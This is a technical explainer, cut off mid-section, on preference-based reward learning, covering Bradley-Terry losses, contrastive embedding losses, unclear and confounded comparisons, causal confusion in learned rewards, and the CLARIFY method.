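# Ambiguous preference comparisons in reward learning, and how contrastive training is meant to resolve them

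## Preference comparisons, reward models and contrastive losses

Preference-based reward learning trains a computer program towards a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. A person compares two samples of the program's behaviour and says which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such answers how to score behaviour, and the first program then trains to earn high scores. Chatbot developers use the method to make language models more helpful, and usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Roboticists, who tend to call it preference-based reinforcement learning, use it for movements that people can easily recognise but struggle to specify.

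Each answer to a preference comparison carries little information, and some carry less than they seem to. The person may be unable to tell which sample is better, or may answer firmly even though the answer fits several different rewards. One family of proposed remedies is contrastive training, which teaches a neural network to place some items close together and others far apart. Both the problem and the remedy modify a standard procedure, which this section describes first.

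### From two clips to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the approach to learning from preferences that most methods in the field still follow closely, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step, and the environment returns a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the total reward. No one knows how to write a suitable reward for tasks such as scrambling an egg or cleaning a table, so the reward has to come from a person's comparisons.

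One of their tasks was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. At first the policy moves the robot more or less at random. The program cuts two short segments from the recorded motion and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. In clip A, for example, the robot might leave the ground and begin to rotate, while in clip B it topples over. A query consists of the two clips and the question of which is better. The person can choose A, choose B, call them equally good, or declare them incomparable. If the person chooses A, the program stores the two segments in a database with the weights (1, 0). If the person calls them equally good, it stores them with (½, ½). If the person cannot compare them, it discards the query.

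The reward model is a neural network that takes the observation and action at one time step and returns a number. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's predicted return. Training adjusts the network until the clips that people preferred tend to have higher predicted returns. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the policy's new motion supplies new queries. After 900 queries, which took less than an hour, Hopper was doing one backflip after another and landing upright.

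Backflips have no official score, so Christiano and colleagues also ran eight standard simulated robotics tasks whose built-in reward they hid from the learner. With 700 answers, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the hidden reward. For comparison, they replaced the person with a program that always picks the segment with the higher sum of hidden rewards, called the true return. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Most later experiments use simulated labellers of some kind, because they are cheap and experimenters can control their mistakes.

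The scheme is the same for language models, with a prompt in place of the robot's situation and written responses in place of clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The reward model was a language model of 6 billion parameters, with the final layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that returns a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tuned the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started from. The score applies to the whole response, whereas the robot's reward is summed over steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes this construction as standard, at sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

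### The Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss

A reward model returns scores and people return choices, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference in returns. Write R(A) and R(B) for the returns of the two segments. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

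The right-hand form is the logistic function. If A's return exceeds B's by 2, the model predicts that the person picks A with probability 0.88. If it exceeds B's by only 0.1, the probability is 0.525, hardly better than a coin toss. The Elo system in chess similarly estimates the chance of winning from a difference in rating points. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the logistic form follows exactly. The derivation assumes that the person never refuses to answer, so someone faced with two nearly equal segments still picks one, almost at random.

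To fit the reward model one minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single query is

loss = −[w(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + w(B) · log P(B preferred to A)],

where w(A) and w(B) are the weights in the database. Let the person choose A. At a predicted difference of 0.1 the loss is 0.64, and at a difference of 2 it falls to 0.13, so training widens the gap. Had the person chosen B while the model favoured A by 2, the loss would be 2.13. The force on the difference equals the distance between the answer and the prediction: 0.475 for the near-tie, 0.12 for the pair the model already ranks correctly with some confidence, and 0.88 for the pair it has the wrong way round. A tie, with its weights of one half each, gives the lowest loss when the two returns are equal, and so it draws them together.

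People also make mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the 0.88 above to 0.84 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. Without these limits, one careless click on an obvious pair could produce an arbitrarily large loss.

The formula uses only differences in return, so adding 5 to every segment's return leaves each prediction unchanged, and the comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Zeng and colleagues point out that, in general, no unique reward function maximises the likelihood of the data. The missing zero point is harmless and easy to set by convention; the InstructGPT team, for instance, shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. A worse problem is that the label records the winner but, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language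 Human Feedback* (2026) observes, not which of its qualities decided the comparison.

### Online and offline learning

In Christiano's procedure, the person keeps answering queries about new behaviour as the agent generates it, which is called online preference learning. The results were poor when the team gathered all the queries at the beginning instead. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the true reward, and the policy then moved into situations those clips did not cover.

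Offline preference learning starts from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without rewards. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) works in this setting. The learner draws pairs of segments from the recordings, sends them to a labeller, fits a reward model to the answers, and computes a policy from the recordings without further trials. This suits robots and other machines for which trial and error is slow or dangerous. It also limits what can be done about unclear queries, because the learner can only choose better among the pairs it already has, while an online learner may in time produce behaviour that is easier to judge. Language model training often falls between online and offline learning. The InstructGPT procedure, for example, allows repeated rounds of comparison and training, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

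### Encoders, embeddings and two contrastive losses

A segment of 50 time steps is a long list of joint angles, velocities and motor commands. Two such lists can differ in thousands of numbers and still look to any observer like the same movement. An encoder is a neural network that turns the list into a much shorter vector, the segment's embedding. Embeddings can be treated as points in space, with a measurable distance between any two. A contrastive loss is one way to make these distances meaningful, which the definition of an encoder doesn't guarantee.

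Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave the margin-based form. Someone first marks pairs of items as similar or dissimilar. For a pair whose embeddings lie at distance D, the loss is

- ½ · D² if the pair is similar,
- ½ · (m − D)² if it is dissimilar and D is less than m, and zero if D is m or more.

The constant m is the margin. Points in a similar pair attract each other at any distance, while points in a dissimilar pair repel each other only when they are less than m apart. For example, suppose the margin is 1 and four points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 0.4, C at 0.7 and D at 2, and only A and B are similar. A pulls B left with a force of 0.4, and C pushes it left with a force of 0.7. If each point moves by a tenth of the total force on it, A moves to 0.01, B to 0.29 and C to 0.80, while D stays where it is.

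| Pair | Mark | Distance before | Loss before | Distance after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | similar | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.28 | 0.039 |
| A, C | dissimilar | 0.70 | 0.045 | 0.79 | 0.022 |
| B, C | dissimilar | 0.30 | 0.245 | 0.51 | 0.120 |
| D with A, B or C | dissimilar | 1.30 or more | 0 | 1.20 or more | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.370 | | 0.181 |

In a real encoder, the embeddings can't move independently because training changes the network's shared weights, which also shifts the embeddings of segments that no one has labeled.

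The pushing term is necessary because, with attraction alone, the encoder could reach a loss of zero by sending every input to the same point. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun call this "catastrophic collapse" in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. With the pushing term, collapsing the four points described above would give a loss of 2.5, half a unit for each of the five dissimilar pairs.

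InfoNCE, the second loss in common use, compares several items at a time. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it as a guessing game: given an item (the anchor) and a set of N candidates, exactly one of which truly belongs with it, pick out that one. The true match is the positive and the others are negatives. The version now current scores each candidate by its cosine similarity to the anchor, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and divides by a constant t, the temperature:

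loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/t) / Σ exp(s/t) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity of the positive and the sum runs over all candidates. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, used this form under a different name, NT-Xent. Strictly it is not the 2018 loss, but most recent papers call it InfoNCE, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

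Let the anchor be the vector (1, 0), the positive (0.8, 0.6), and the two negatives (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1). Their similarities to the anchor are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the positive gets a probability of 0.53 and the loss is 0.63. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The temperature also changes how much each negative affects training. At 0.5, the negatives get probabilities of 0.36 and 0.11, so the loss pushes both noticeably away from the anchor. At 0.1, the nearer one gets 0.12 and the farther one almost nothing. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are easiest to mistake for the positive.

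Neither formula defines "similar". Hadsell and colleagues applied the same formula with two different definitions to images of handwritten 4s and 9s, to which they added copies shifted sideways by three or six pixels. When they marked as similar only the images whose pixels nearly matched, the embeddings fell into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. After they marked the shifted copies of an image as similar too, position no longer affected how the embeddings were arranged.

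### Two other things that go by the name "contrastive"

In the example above, at a temperature of 0.1, InfoNCE gave the positive a probability of 0.88, the same as Bradley-Terry gives for a return difference of 2. The two match because the far negative has almost no effect, and without it the InfoNCE probability is the logistic function of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.1 = 2. With a single negative, InfoNCE is the Bradley-Terry loss with scaled similarities in place of returns. Every ordinary reward model therefore trains on a loss that contrasts a preferred item with a rejected one, which is why some authors call it contrastive. But this loss compares only scores, so it treats two segments with equal returns as equal, however differently the robot moved, and does not directly constrain where their embeddings lie.

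*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Hejna and colleagues argue that people judge segments by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than by summed reward. If the only reward comes on reaching a goal, a segment that approaches the goal and one that retreats from it both have a return of zero, although anyone would prefer the first. Under the standard assumption that the optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, an action's regret is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the action. The policy's log-probabilities, summed over the segment, can therefore replace the returns in the Bradley-Terry formula, so fitting the comparisons yields a policy. On simulated manipulation tasks with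 image input, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast.

The contrastive objectives proposed to resolve ambiguity belong to neither of these groups. They are additional losses that shape how an encoder arranges its embeddings. Mu and colleagues, for example, use a loss that pulls the embeddings of two segments together if the labeller could not rank them and pushes them apart if the labeller could. The reward model still learns from the usual cross-entropy loss on the clear answers.

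## Two ways a comparison can be ambiguous

When two segments have nearly equal returns, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a labeller is about equally likely to prefer either one. Most papers call such a query ambiguous, but "unclear" is more exact, because the labeller cannot rank the two clips with confidence. A comparison can also be ambiguous when the labeller has no doubt. If one robot runs faster than another and is also more upright, anyone will prefer it, but we can't tell from the answer whether speed or posture was the reason. Such a comparison is confounded, meaning that its clear answer fits several different rewards.

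Authors use the word "disentangle" for both problems. Dealing with unclear queries requires separating the questions people can answer from those they cannot, while dealing with confounding requires separating features of behaviour that occur together in the data.

### How well people rank near-ties

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested the coin-toss prediction directly. Labellers watched pairs of clips, each 1.5 seconds (50 time steps) long, and picked the one that better achieved a stated goal. For Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the goal was to run as fast as possible, with distance covered as the tie-breaker. The team collected 60 answers at each of several differences in true return. The answers matched the true ranking less often as the difference shrank.

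For CLARIFY, Mu and colleagues repeated the test but let the labellers skip queries. The return differences were 300, 100 and 10 on two robot-arm tasks (turning a dial and hammering a nail), and 30, 10 and 1 on a task in which a two-legged robot walks. As the difference shrank, people answered a smaller share of the queries, and a smaller share of their answers agreed with the true return.

People skipped more queries, and their accuracy on the ones they answered also fell. If they had always known when they could not tell, they would have skipped the hard pairs and accuracy would have stayed high. A skip button therefore catches only some of the unclear queries, and the rest enter the database as ordinary answers.

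The labellers in both tests were the authors, who knew the tasks and what they hoped to find. The samples were also small. With 60 answers and a true match rate of 75%, chance alone can move the observed rate by about 11 percentage points either way. The written instructions may also have caused some of the errors. For the walking robot, labellers had to judge stability first, consider movement only if stability was equal, and look at upright posture last. The benchmark's reward merges its components into one number, so the instructions can favour a robot that is slightly steadier but much slower, even though its return is lower. A labeller who saw every difference and followed the instructions would then be marked wrong, most likely where the returns are close. The downward trend is probably still real, but such tests can't establish the difference at which ordinary people begin to guess.

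Two clips can also have similar returns without looking alike. One car may drive fast and another safely, and a passenger who sees every detail of both may still be unable to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes indifference from incomparability, either of which a person might express as "I can't tell." Indifference means that the options are equivalent. Incomparability arises either because the information is incomplete, the question is vague or the person is confused, or because the person sees a real conflict between goals. The paper notes that practical methods discard all of these cases.

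### Skips, half labels and ties

Suppose the reward model predicts that segment A's return is 2 higher than segment B's, and the labeller cannot rank the two segments. The force on the predicted difference depends on how the experimenter records this. The table gives the force in each case, on the same scale as the forces of the cross-entropy loss described earlier. A negative force pulls the two returns together.

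| How the experimenter records "I can't tell" | Force on a predicted difference of 2 |
|---|---|
| Skip the query | 0 |
| Label it ½ and ½ | −0.38 |
| Fit a model with ties, and record a tie | −0.20 |
| Demand an answer, and get a random one | +0.12 or −0.88 |

Skipping removes the query from the loss, so the prediction of 2 stays, however wrong it is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) handles the label "no preference" this way, with a model that reads images and text replacing the labeller. Skipping also affects training on the remaining answers. If a labeller answers only the clear pairs, and always correctly, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gaps widen, and there are no near-ties to limit them. The size of the gaps then depends on how long the training ran and how the network limits its outputs, and is a poor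 measure of how strong the preferences were.

The half label suits a person who means "these are equally good", but it does harm when the person means "I couldn't see". If the clip ended just before the robot landed, the true difference might be 3, and the label would still pull the predicted difference towards zero. A random answer has the same effect on average, since +0.12 and −0.88 average to −0.38. The two methods therefore give similar results over hundreds of similar queries, but over a handful, random answers can push the reward model firmly in the wrong direction.

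A model with ties treats "no difference" as a third outcome with its own probability. Drago and colleagues propose one with four outcomes. With a single goal, and with incomparability left out, it reduces to the following, where d is the difference in returns and a is a constant that expresses how readily the person declares a tie:

- P(A better) = exp(d/2) / Z
- P(B better) = exp(−d/2) / Z
- P(tie) = exp(a) / Z

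Z is the sum of the three numerators. When the answer is not a tie, the odds are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. With a = 1, the probability of a tie is 0.58 when the returns are equal, 0.47 at a difference of 2 and 0.27 at a difference of 4. A tie is therefore only moderate evidence that the returns are close, so it pulls the predicted returns together less strongly than the half label does. A clear answer has more influence than under Bradley-Terry, because the person could have declared a tie and did not. If the person picks A at a predicted difference of 2, the gradient that widens the gap is 0.30, against 0.12 under Bradley-Terry. The model requires estimating one more constant, which surely differs between people.

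Drago and colleagues' full model scores each option on several goals and makes "incomparable" a more likely answer the more the goals conflict. In an example with two goals, speed and safety, the constant for ties is 0.5, the constant for incomparability is 0 and the sensitivity to conflict is 1. If the first car is ahead by 2 on both goals, the person prefers it with probability 0.73. If it is ahead by 2 on speed and behind by 2 on safety, the most likely answer is "incomparable", with probability 0.82. A refusal to choose is therefore evidence of where goals conflict, but it fits a fast and dangerous first car just as well as a slow and safe one. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly at these extremes can have a convex (bowl-shaped) loss for every answer, so a fitting procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best.

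Where CLARIFY skips a near-tie, LiRE, a rival method for offline data, labels it ½, as Mu and colleagues point out.

### The rules of simulated labellers

Simulated labellers use different definitions of an unclear query. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of these labellers, each with one human failing. In the table, "return" means the true return, and the experimenter sets the number ε.

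| Labeller | Departure from perfect answers |
|---|---|
| CLARIFY | Skips if the two segments' returns differ by less than ε times the return of an average segment (ε = 0.5 or 0.7) |
| S-EPOA | Answers at random if the returns of the two whole trajectories differ by less than ε times the average of the latest ten (ε = 0.1 to 0.3) |
| B-Pref, Skip | Skips if both segments' returns fall below a threshold |
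| B-Pref, Equal | Answers ½ and ½ if the segments' returns differ by less than a threshold |
| B-Pref, Stoc | Answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| B-Pref, Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, on any pair |
| B-Pref, Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so that the end of the clip dominates |

CLARIFY calls ε the "skip rate", but ε sets a threshold, and the share of queries skipped depends on which queries the learner asks. If the average reward is 2 per step, an average 50-step segment has a return of 100, and at ε = 0.5 the labeller skips every pair whose returns differ by less than 50. It labels all other pairs correctly. The labeller therefore skips exactly the pairs it cannot tell apart, but the human test with the skip button suggests that people do not.

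S-EPOA's rule is based on the returns of whole trajectories, the full recorded runs from which the learner cuts segments, so it depends on behaviour that a person comparing the segments would never see. Suppose two runs have the same total return, but in one the robot sprints and then falls, while in the other it walks steadily throughout. Choosing between a clip of the fall and a clip of the walk is easy, yet the labeller answers at random because the totals match. If two nearly identical clips come from runs with very different totals, the labeller always answers correctly. Mu and colleagues argue that people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness, which may be true, but people in their own human test judged 1.5 seconds at a time. The rule's threshold also rises as the agent improves, since it depends on recent returns.

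B-Pref's Skip labeller differs from both. It discards a pair of bad clips even when one is plainly less bad, and it ranks two excellent clips however close they are in quality. The Myopic labeller imitates a person who remembers mostly how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues trained agents online with each kind of labeller. The agents did fairly well when the labeller answered correctly, skipped or gave half labels, and often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake labellers, which give wrong answers. On the task of making a four-legged robot walk, skips and half labels led to better agents than correct answers to every query, which is surprising because a correct answer should contain more information than no answer. The half labels probably helped because the cross-entropy loss does not depend on how narrowly a segment won.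 A correct answer about two nearly equal segments pushes their predicted rewards apart as hard as a correct answer about two very different ones, so the reward model learns gaps that do not exist. If so, it is often better to leave an unclear query out of the reward fit, or to label it a tie, than to force a choice.

### Clear answers that settle little

None of this addresses confounding. Suppose, for example, that a walking robot's true reward is 0.4 times its speed plus 0.6 times its posture, each measured over the whole segment. The learner is given these two features but not their weights. Its queries differ only in how far the first segment is ahead of the second on each feature.

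If the first segment in a query is ahead by 2 on both speed and posture, a difference of (2, 2), the return difference is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, and the person picks that segment with probability 0.88. The question is easy to answer, but a preference for the first segment shows only that the two weights have a positive sum. Weights of 0.4 + k for speed and 0.6 − k for posture give the same return difference for any k. With k = 1, for example, the weights are 1.4 and −0.4, which would reward slouching. Asking a thousand such questions would give a precise estimate of the sum of the weights but leave k as uncertain as before.

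The mistake stays hidden until the policy finds behaviour outside the recordings. Suppose it finds a crouched sprint that scores 5 higher than the ordinary walk on speed and 5 lower on posture. The sprint's true return is 1 lower than the walk's, but under the weights 1.4 and −0.4 it is 9 higher, so reinforcement learning will train the policy towards the sprint.

A query with a difference of (1, −1) tests which weight is larger, which is what the learner needs to know. But the return difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the person picks the first segment with probability 0.45, and many people would say they can't tell. With a difference of (0, 2), the return difference is 1.2 and the probability rises to 0.77, but speed is held constant, so the answer depends only on posture.

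The usual measure of how much an answer reveals about an unknown quantity is the Fisher information. For an answer with probability p, this is p(1 − p) times the square of the factor that multiplies the unknown quantity in the return difference. After n answers, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(n × information). For (2, 2), the return difference is twice the sum of the weights, so the information about the sum is 4 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.42. The figures in each of the last two columns of the table apply when the other quantity is already known.

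| Difference in (speed, posture) | Return difference | Chance of picking the first segment | Information about the sum of the weights | Information about the gap between the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 2) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The question that is hardest for the person gives the most information about the gap between the weights. Estimating that gap takes many answers, because the true gap is only 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1 requires about 400. It also depends on people answering near-ties as Bradley-Terry assumes, choosing the better option slightly more than half the time. If they skip the question, the reward model gets no data from it. If they answer completely at random, or the experimenter records the answer as ½ and ½, the fit moves towards equal weights, which is slightly wrong. A method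 that avoids unclear queries may therefore avoid the ones that would resolve the confounding.

A comparison can be both clear and informative. A difference of (10, −10) gives a return difference of −2, so people answer it as firmly as the easy question, and it carries about forty times as much information about the gap as (1, −1) does. But this comparison requires a recording of a robot that is much faster and much less upright than another. If an offline learner's recordings contain only good and bad walkers, and the good ones are both faster and more upright, it has no such pair to show.

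### Causal confusion in learned rewards

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues made the first systematic study of this kind of failure. They used three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They produced trajectories of varied quality by replacing some of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program then ranked pairs of trajectories by true return.

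The set-up favored the reward model. Its inputs included all the information that the true reward depends on, and it trained on 52,326 comparisons, which equals the number of pairs that 324 trajectories yield. It correctly ranked more than 90% of pairs of new trajectories of the same kind. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
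|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so the reinforcement learning had not failed. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

In nearly all the recordings for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Its distance to the mouth therefore shrank together with its signed position, which was positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The reward model used the signed position, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and beyond. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. High-reward states in its recordings tended slightly to involve high joint speed, so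 the reward model learned a small bonus for joint speed. That bonus became very large once the arm moved far faster than in any recording.

Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input in the reaching task, where the true reward does not depend on them. Performance improved drastically, and the more of these distractor features they left in, the worse it became. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which the reward model also needs. Hiding relevant features was far worse. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward without seeing the food still reached 99%. In the itch-scratching task, no change to the data or network worked until the team added an explicit signal for "scratched".

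In the main experiment every answer was correct, so no way of recording doubt could have prevented these failures. When the team simulated doubt, either with Bradley-Terry noise or by having labellers skip pairs in which both trajectories were poor, the policies were far worse than with perfect answers, even though accuracy on new pairs was as high or higher. In B-Pref, by contrast, skipping helped on one task. This may be because an agent that learns online keeps producing new clips, whereas a fixed dataset without comparisons of poor behaviour contains little to correct a policy that starts to behave poorly.

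The trajectories were synthetic and the reward networks small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, so the percentages do not carry over to large models, but the mechanism is more general. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence of a reward model's quality if those comparisons share the training data's correlations. In one case, Tien and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 98.5% to 99.5% while the resulting policy got worse. The endless Pong rallies in Christiano's experiments look like an earlier case of much the same problem.

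### What comparisons leave undetermined

How much it matters that comparisons fit more than one reward depends on which rewards remain in the running.

If people compare whole trajectories and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, enough comparisons determine everything about the reward scale except its zero point. Drago and colleagues show, however, that scoring several goals at once leaves more than the zero point undetermined. The missing zero point is harmless only when every episode has the same length. If the agent can end an episode early, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes what it learns. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per step teaches it to prolong the episode, and a penalty teaches it to finish quickly.

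Comparisons between whole trajectories constrain the reward of each step less than they constrain the total return. A potential is any function that assigns a number to every state. If we add to each step's reward the potential of the state reached minus the potential of the state left, the intermediate terms cancel over a trajectory, and its return changes by the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If all trajectories start in the same state with potential 3 and end in states with potential 0, every return falls by 3 and no comparison between whole trajectories changes. Infinitely many step-by-step rewards therefore fit the same comparisons.

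This freedom is harmless. Müller and Kudenko, crediting Ng and colleagues (1999), explain that adding such terms leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, provided that terminal states have potential zero. With a discount factor, one multiplies the potential of the state reached by that factor. Comparing short segments removes much of the freedom anyway, because the segments begin and end in different states. A segment that leads from potential 1 to potential 4 gains 3 and its reverse loses 3, so the predicted difference between the two shifts by 6, and people's answers can rule out the change.

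When features are confounded, the same comparisons can fit rewards that have different best policies. In the speed-and-posture example, the weights 0.4 + k and 0.6 − k give the same return difference for every k when the feature difference is (2, 2), but different values of k score the crouched sprint differently. With linear rewards, the comparisons determine the weights only if every change to the weights changes at least one observed return difference. This requires as many linearly independent feature differences as there are features. With two features, that means two independent differences, such as (2, 2) and (0, 2).

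Real data seldom violate this condition completely. In the recordings of Tien and colleagues, the correlations were imperfect, and accuracy rose slightly when they removed the distractors, so the comparisons held some evidence against the wrong reward. That evidence was weak, and training still produced the wrong reward, which shows that a dataset can be sufficient in theory but too lopsided to be useful.

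### Labellers who want different things

Everything so far assumes that one true reward underlies the answers. When several people label, they may disagree because they value different things, in which case contradictory answers reflect neither error nor doubt. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed on only about 65% of comparisons between responses. They attribute much of the disagreement to context missing from the question. For example, a chatbot asked why the sky is blue may respond with physics or with a story about a flashlight, and which response is better depends on whether a physicist or a five-year-old asked.

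To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs, so that the preferred response to a prompt flips when the context changes. A reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 51% without the context, which is chance level, and 86.7% with it.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such a division among labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The best fit is a return difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, which is also what the model would fit if every labeller found A barely better. Pitis and colleagues note that, when contexts stay hidden, the standard model in effect ranks options by the Borda rule. This voting method scores an option by how often it beats the others, so a minority with a great deal at stake gets no extra weight.

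The remedy here has to represent the disagreement itself, either by supplying the missing context or by learning more than one reward. A skip button does not help, because each person finds the question easy, and isolating one feature at a time would only show more exactly what people disagree about. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the second approach for robots. They sort users into a fixed number of groups and fit one reward model per group, using good-or-bad labels on single clips instead of comparisons between two.

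## How CLARIFY learns which behaviours people can tell apart

When a labeller skips an unclear query, they have still spent time on it, and the reward model learns nothing. CLARIFY tries to predict which pairs of segments a person will be able to rank before anyone asks them. It trains an encoder to give each segment an embedding of 16 numbers, placing segments that people can distinguish far apart and those they can't close together. CLARIFY then uses the distance between two embeddings to predict whether the query will be clear.

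The encoder learns from the unlabelled recordings and from the answers collected so far. For each query, the labeller picks the better of two segments, or skips the query if they cannot compare them. The encoder trains on skipped queries too, although the reward model does not.

Training starts with 50 randomly chosen queries and 20,000 gradient steps on the encoder. The learner then repeatedly selects 50 more queries, adds the answers to its dataset and trains the encoder for another 2,000 steps. On the robot-arm tasks, where Mu and colleagues allow 1,000 queries in total, this adds up to 58,000 steps, about a third of them taken when only 50 answers exist. The encoder is therefore most likely to overfit at the start, memorising these answers instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new pairs.

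The encoder minimises a sum of four losses:

L = L(reconstruction) + 0.1 · L(ambiguity) + 1 · L(quadrilateral) + 0.1 · L(norm).

### The ambiguity loss

The ambiguity loss states the aim of the method almost literally:

L(ambiguity) = mean distance over unclear pairs − mean distance over clear pairs.

This loss resembles the margin-based loss of Hadsell and colleagues but has no margin, so it keeps pushing the two segments of a clear pair apart, however far apart they already are. If some arrangement of the embeddings has a loss of −1, doubling every distance gives −2, so the loss has no minimum unless something else limits the size of the embeddings.

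Mu and colleagues name two more problems with using this loss alone. It can overfit when there are few answers, and it can map unclear segments to the same point, which they call representation collapse. To illustrate the collapse, suppose four segments A, B, C and D have values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and a labeller skips any pair whose values differ by less than 0.3. The neighbouring pairs A–B, B–C and C–D are unclear, and the other three pairs are clear. Suppose also that the embeddings must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin.

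| Arrangement | Positions of A, B, C, D | Mean distance, clear pairs | Mean distance, unclear pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 | 1.56 | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Two clusters | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 | −1.33 |

The even spacing represents the values accurately, but the two clusters have a lower loss, and no other arrangement has a loss below theirs, even in more than one dimension. In the clustered arrangement, A and B are indistinguishable, as are C and D. B and C, which the labeller could not rank, are as far apart as any clear pair.

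The loss also doesn't depend on which segment the labeller preferred, so it would be the same if every labeller had given the opposite answer to every clear query.

Mu and colleagues define the third label as "too similar to compare", but a labeller may also skip two segments that look quite different. In the earlier example of the walking robot, a segment that is ahead by 1 on speed and behind by 1 on posture has almost the same return as the other segment, so the simulated labeller skips the pair and the loss pulls the two embeddings together. The encoder therefore learns to treat the two behaviours as alike, even though a learner would need to ask about the difference between them to resolve the confounding.

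People may also skip a comparison because the two clips show different subtasks. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by the same researchers as CLARIFY, considers tasks with several stages, such as going to an object, grasping it and carrying it back. An efficient approach is hard to compare with a precise grasp. People shown 20-step clips of an expert opening a window tended to prefer the clip that started later, so even a clear answer may show only which stage is nearer to completion. CLARIFY's ambiguity loss would place an approach and a grasp close together whenever someone failed to rank them. STAIR instead trains with a version of InfoNCE that places states close together when the agent can easily get from one to the other, and it prioritises queries whose two segments belong to the same stage. The simulated labeller in the CLARIFY experiments skips only near-ties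 in return, so those experiments don't measure how much harm skips caused by comparing different stages would do.

### The quadrilateral loss

The second contrastive loss uses the information about who won. It takes two clear queries at a time. Write W₁ and L₁ for the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected segment in one query, W₂ and L₂ for those in the other, and d for the distance between two embeddings. Then

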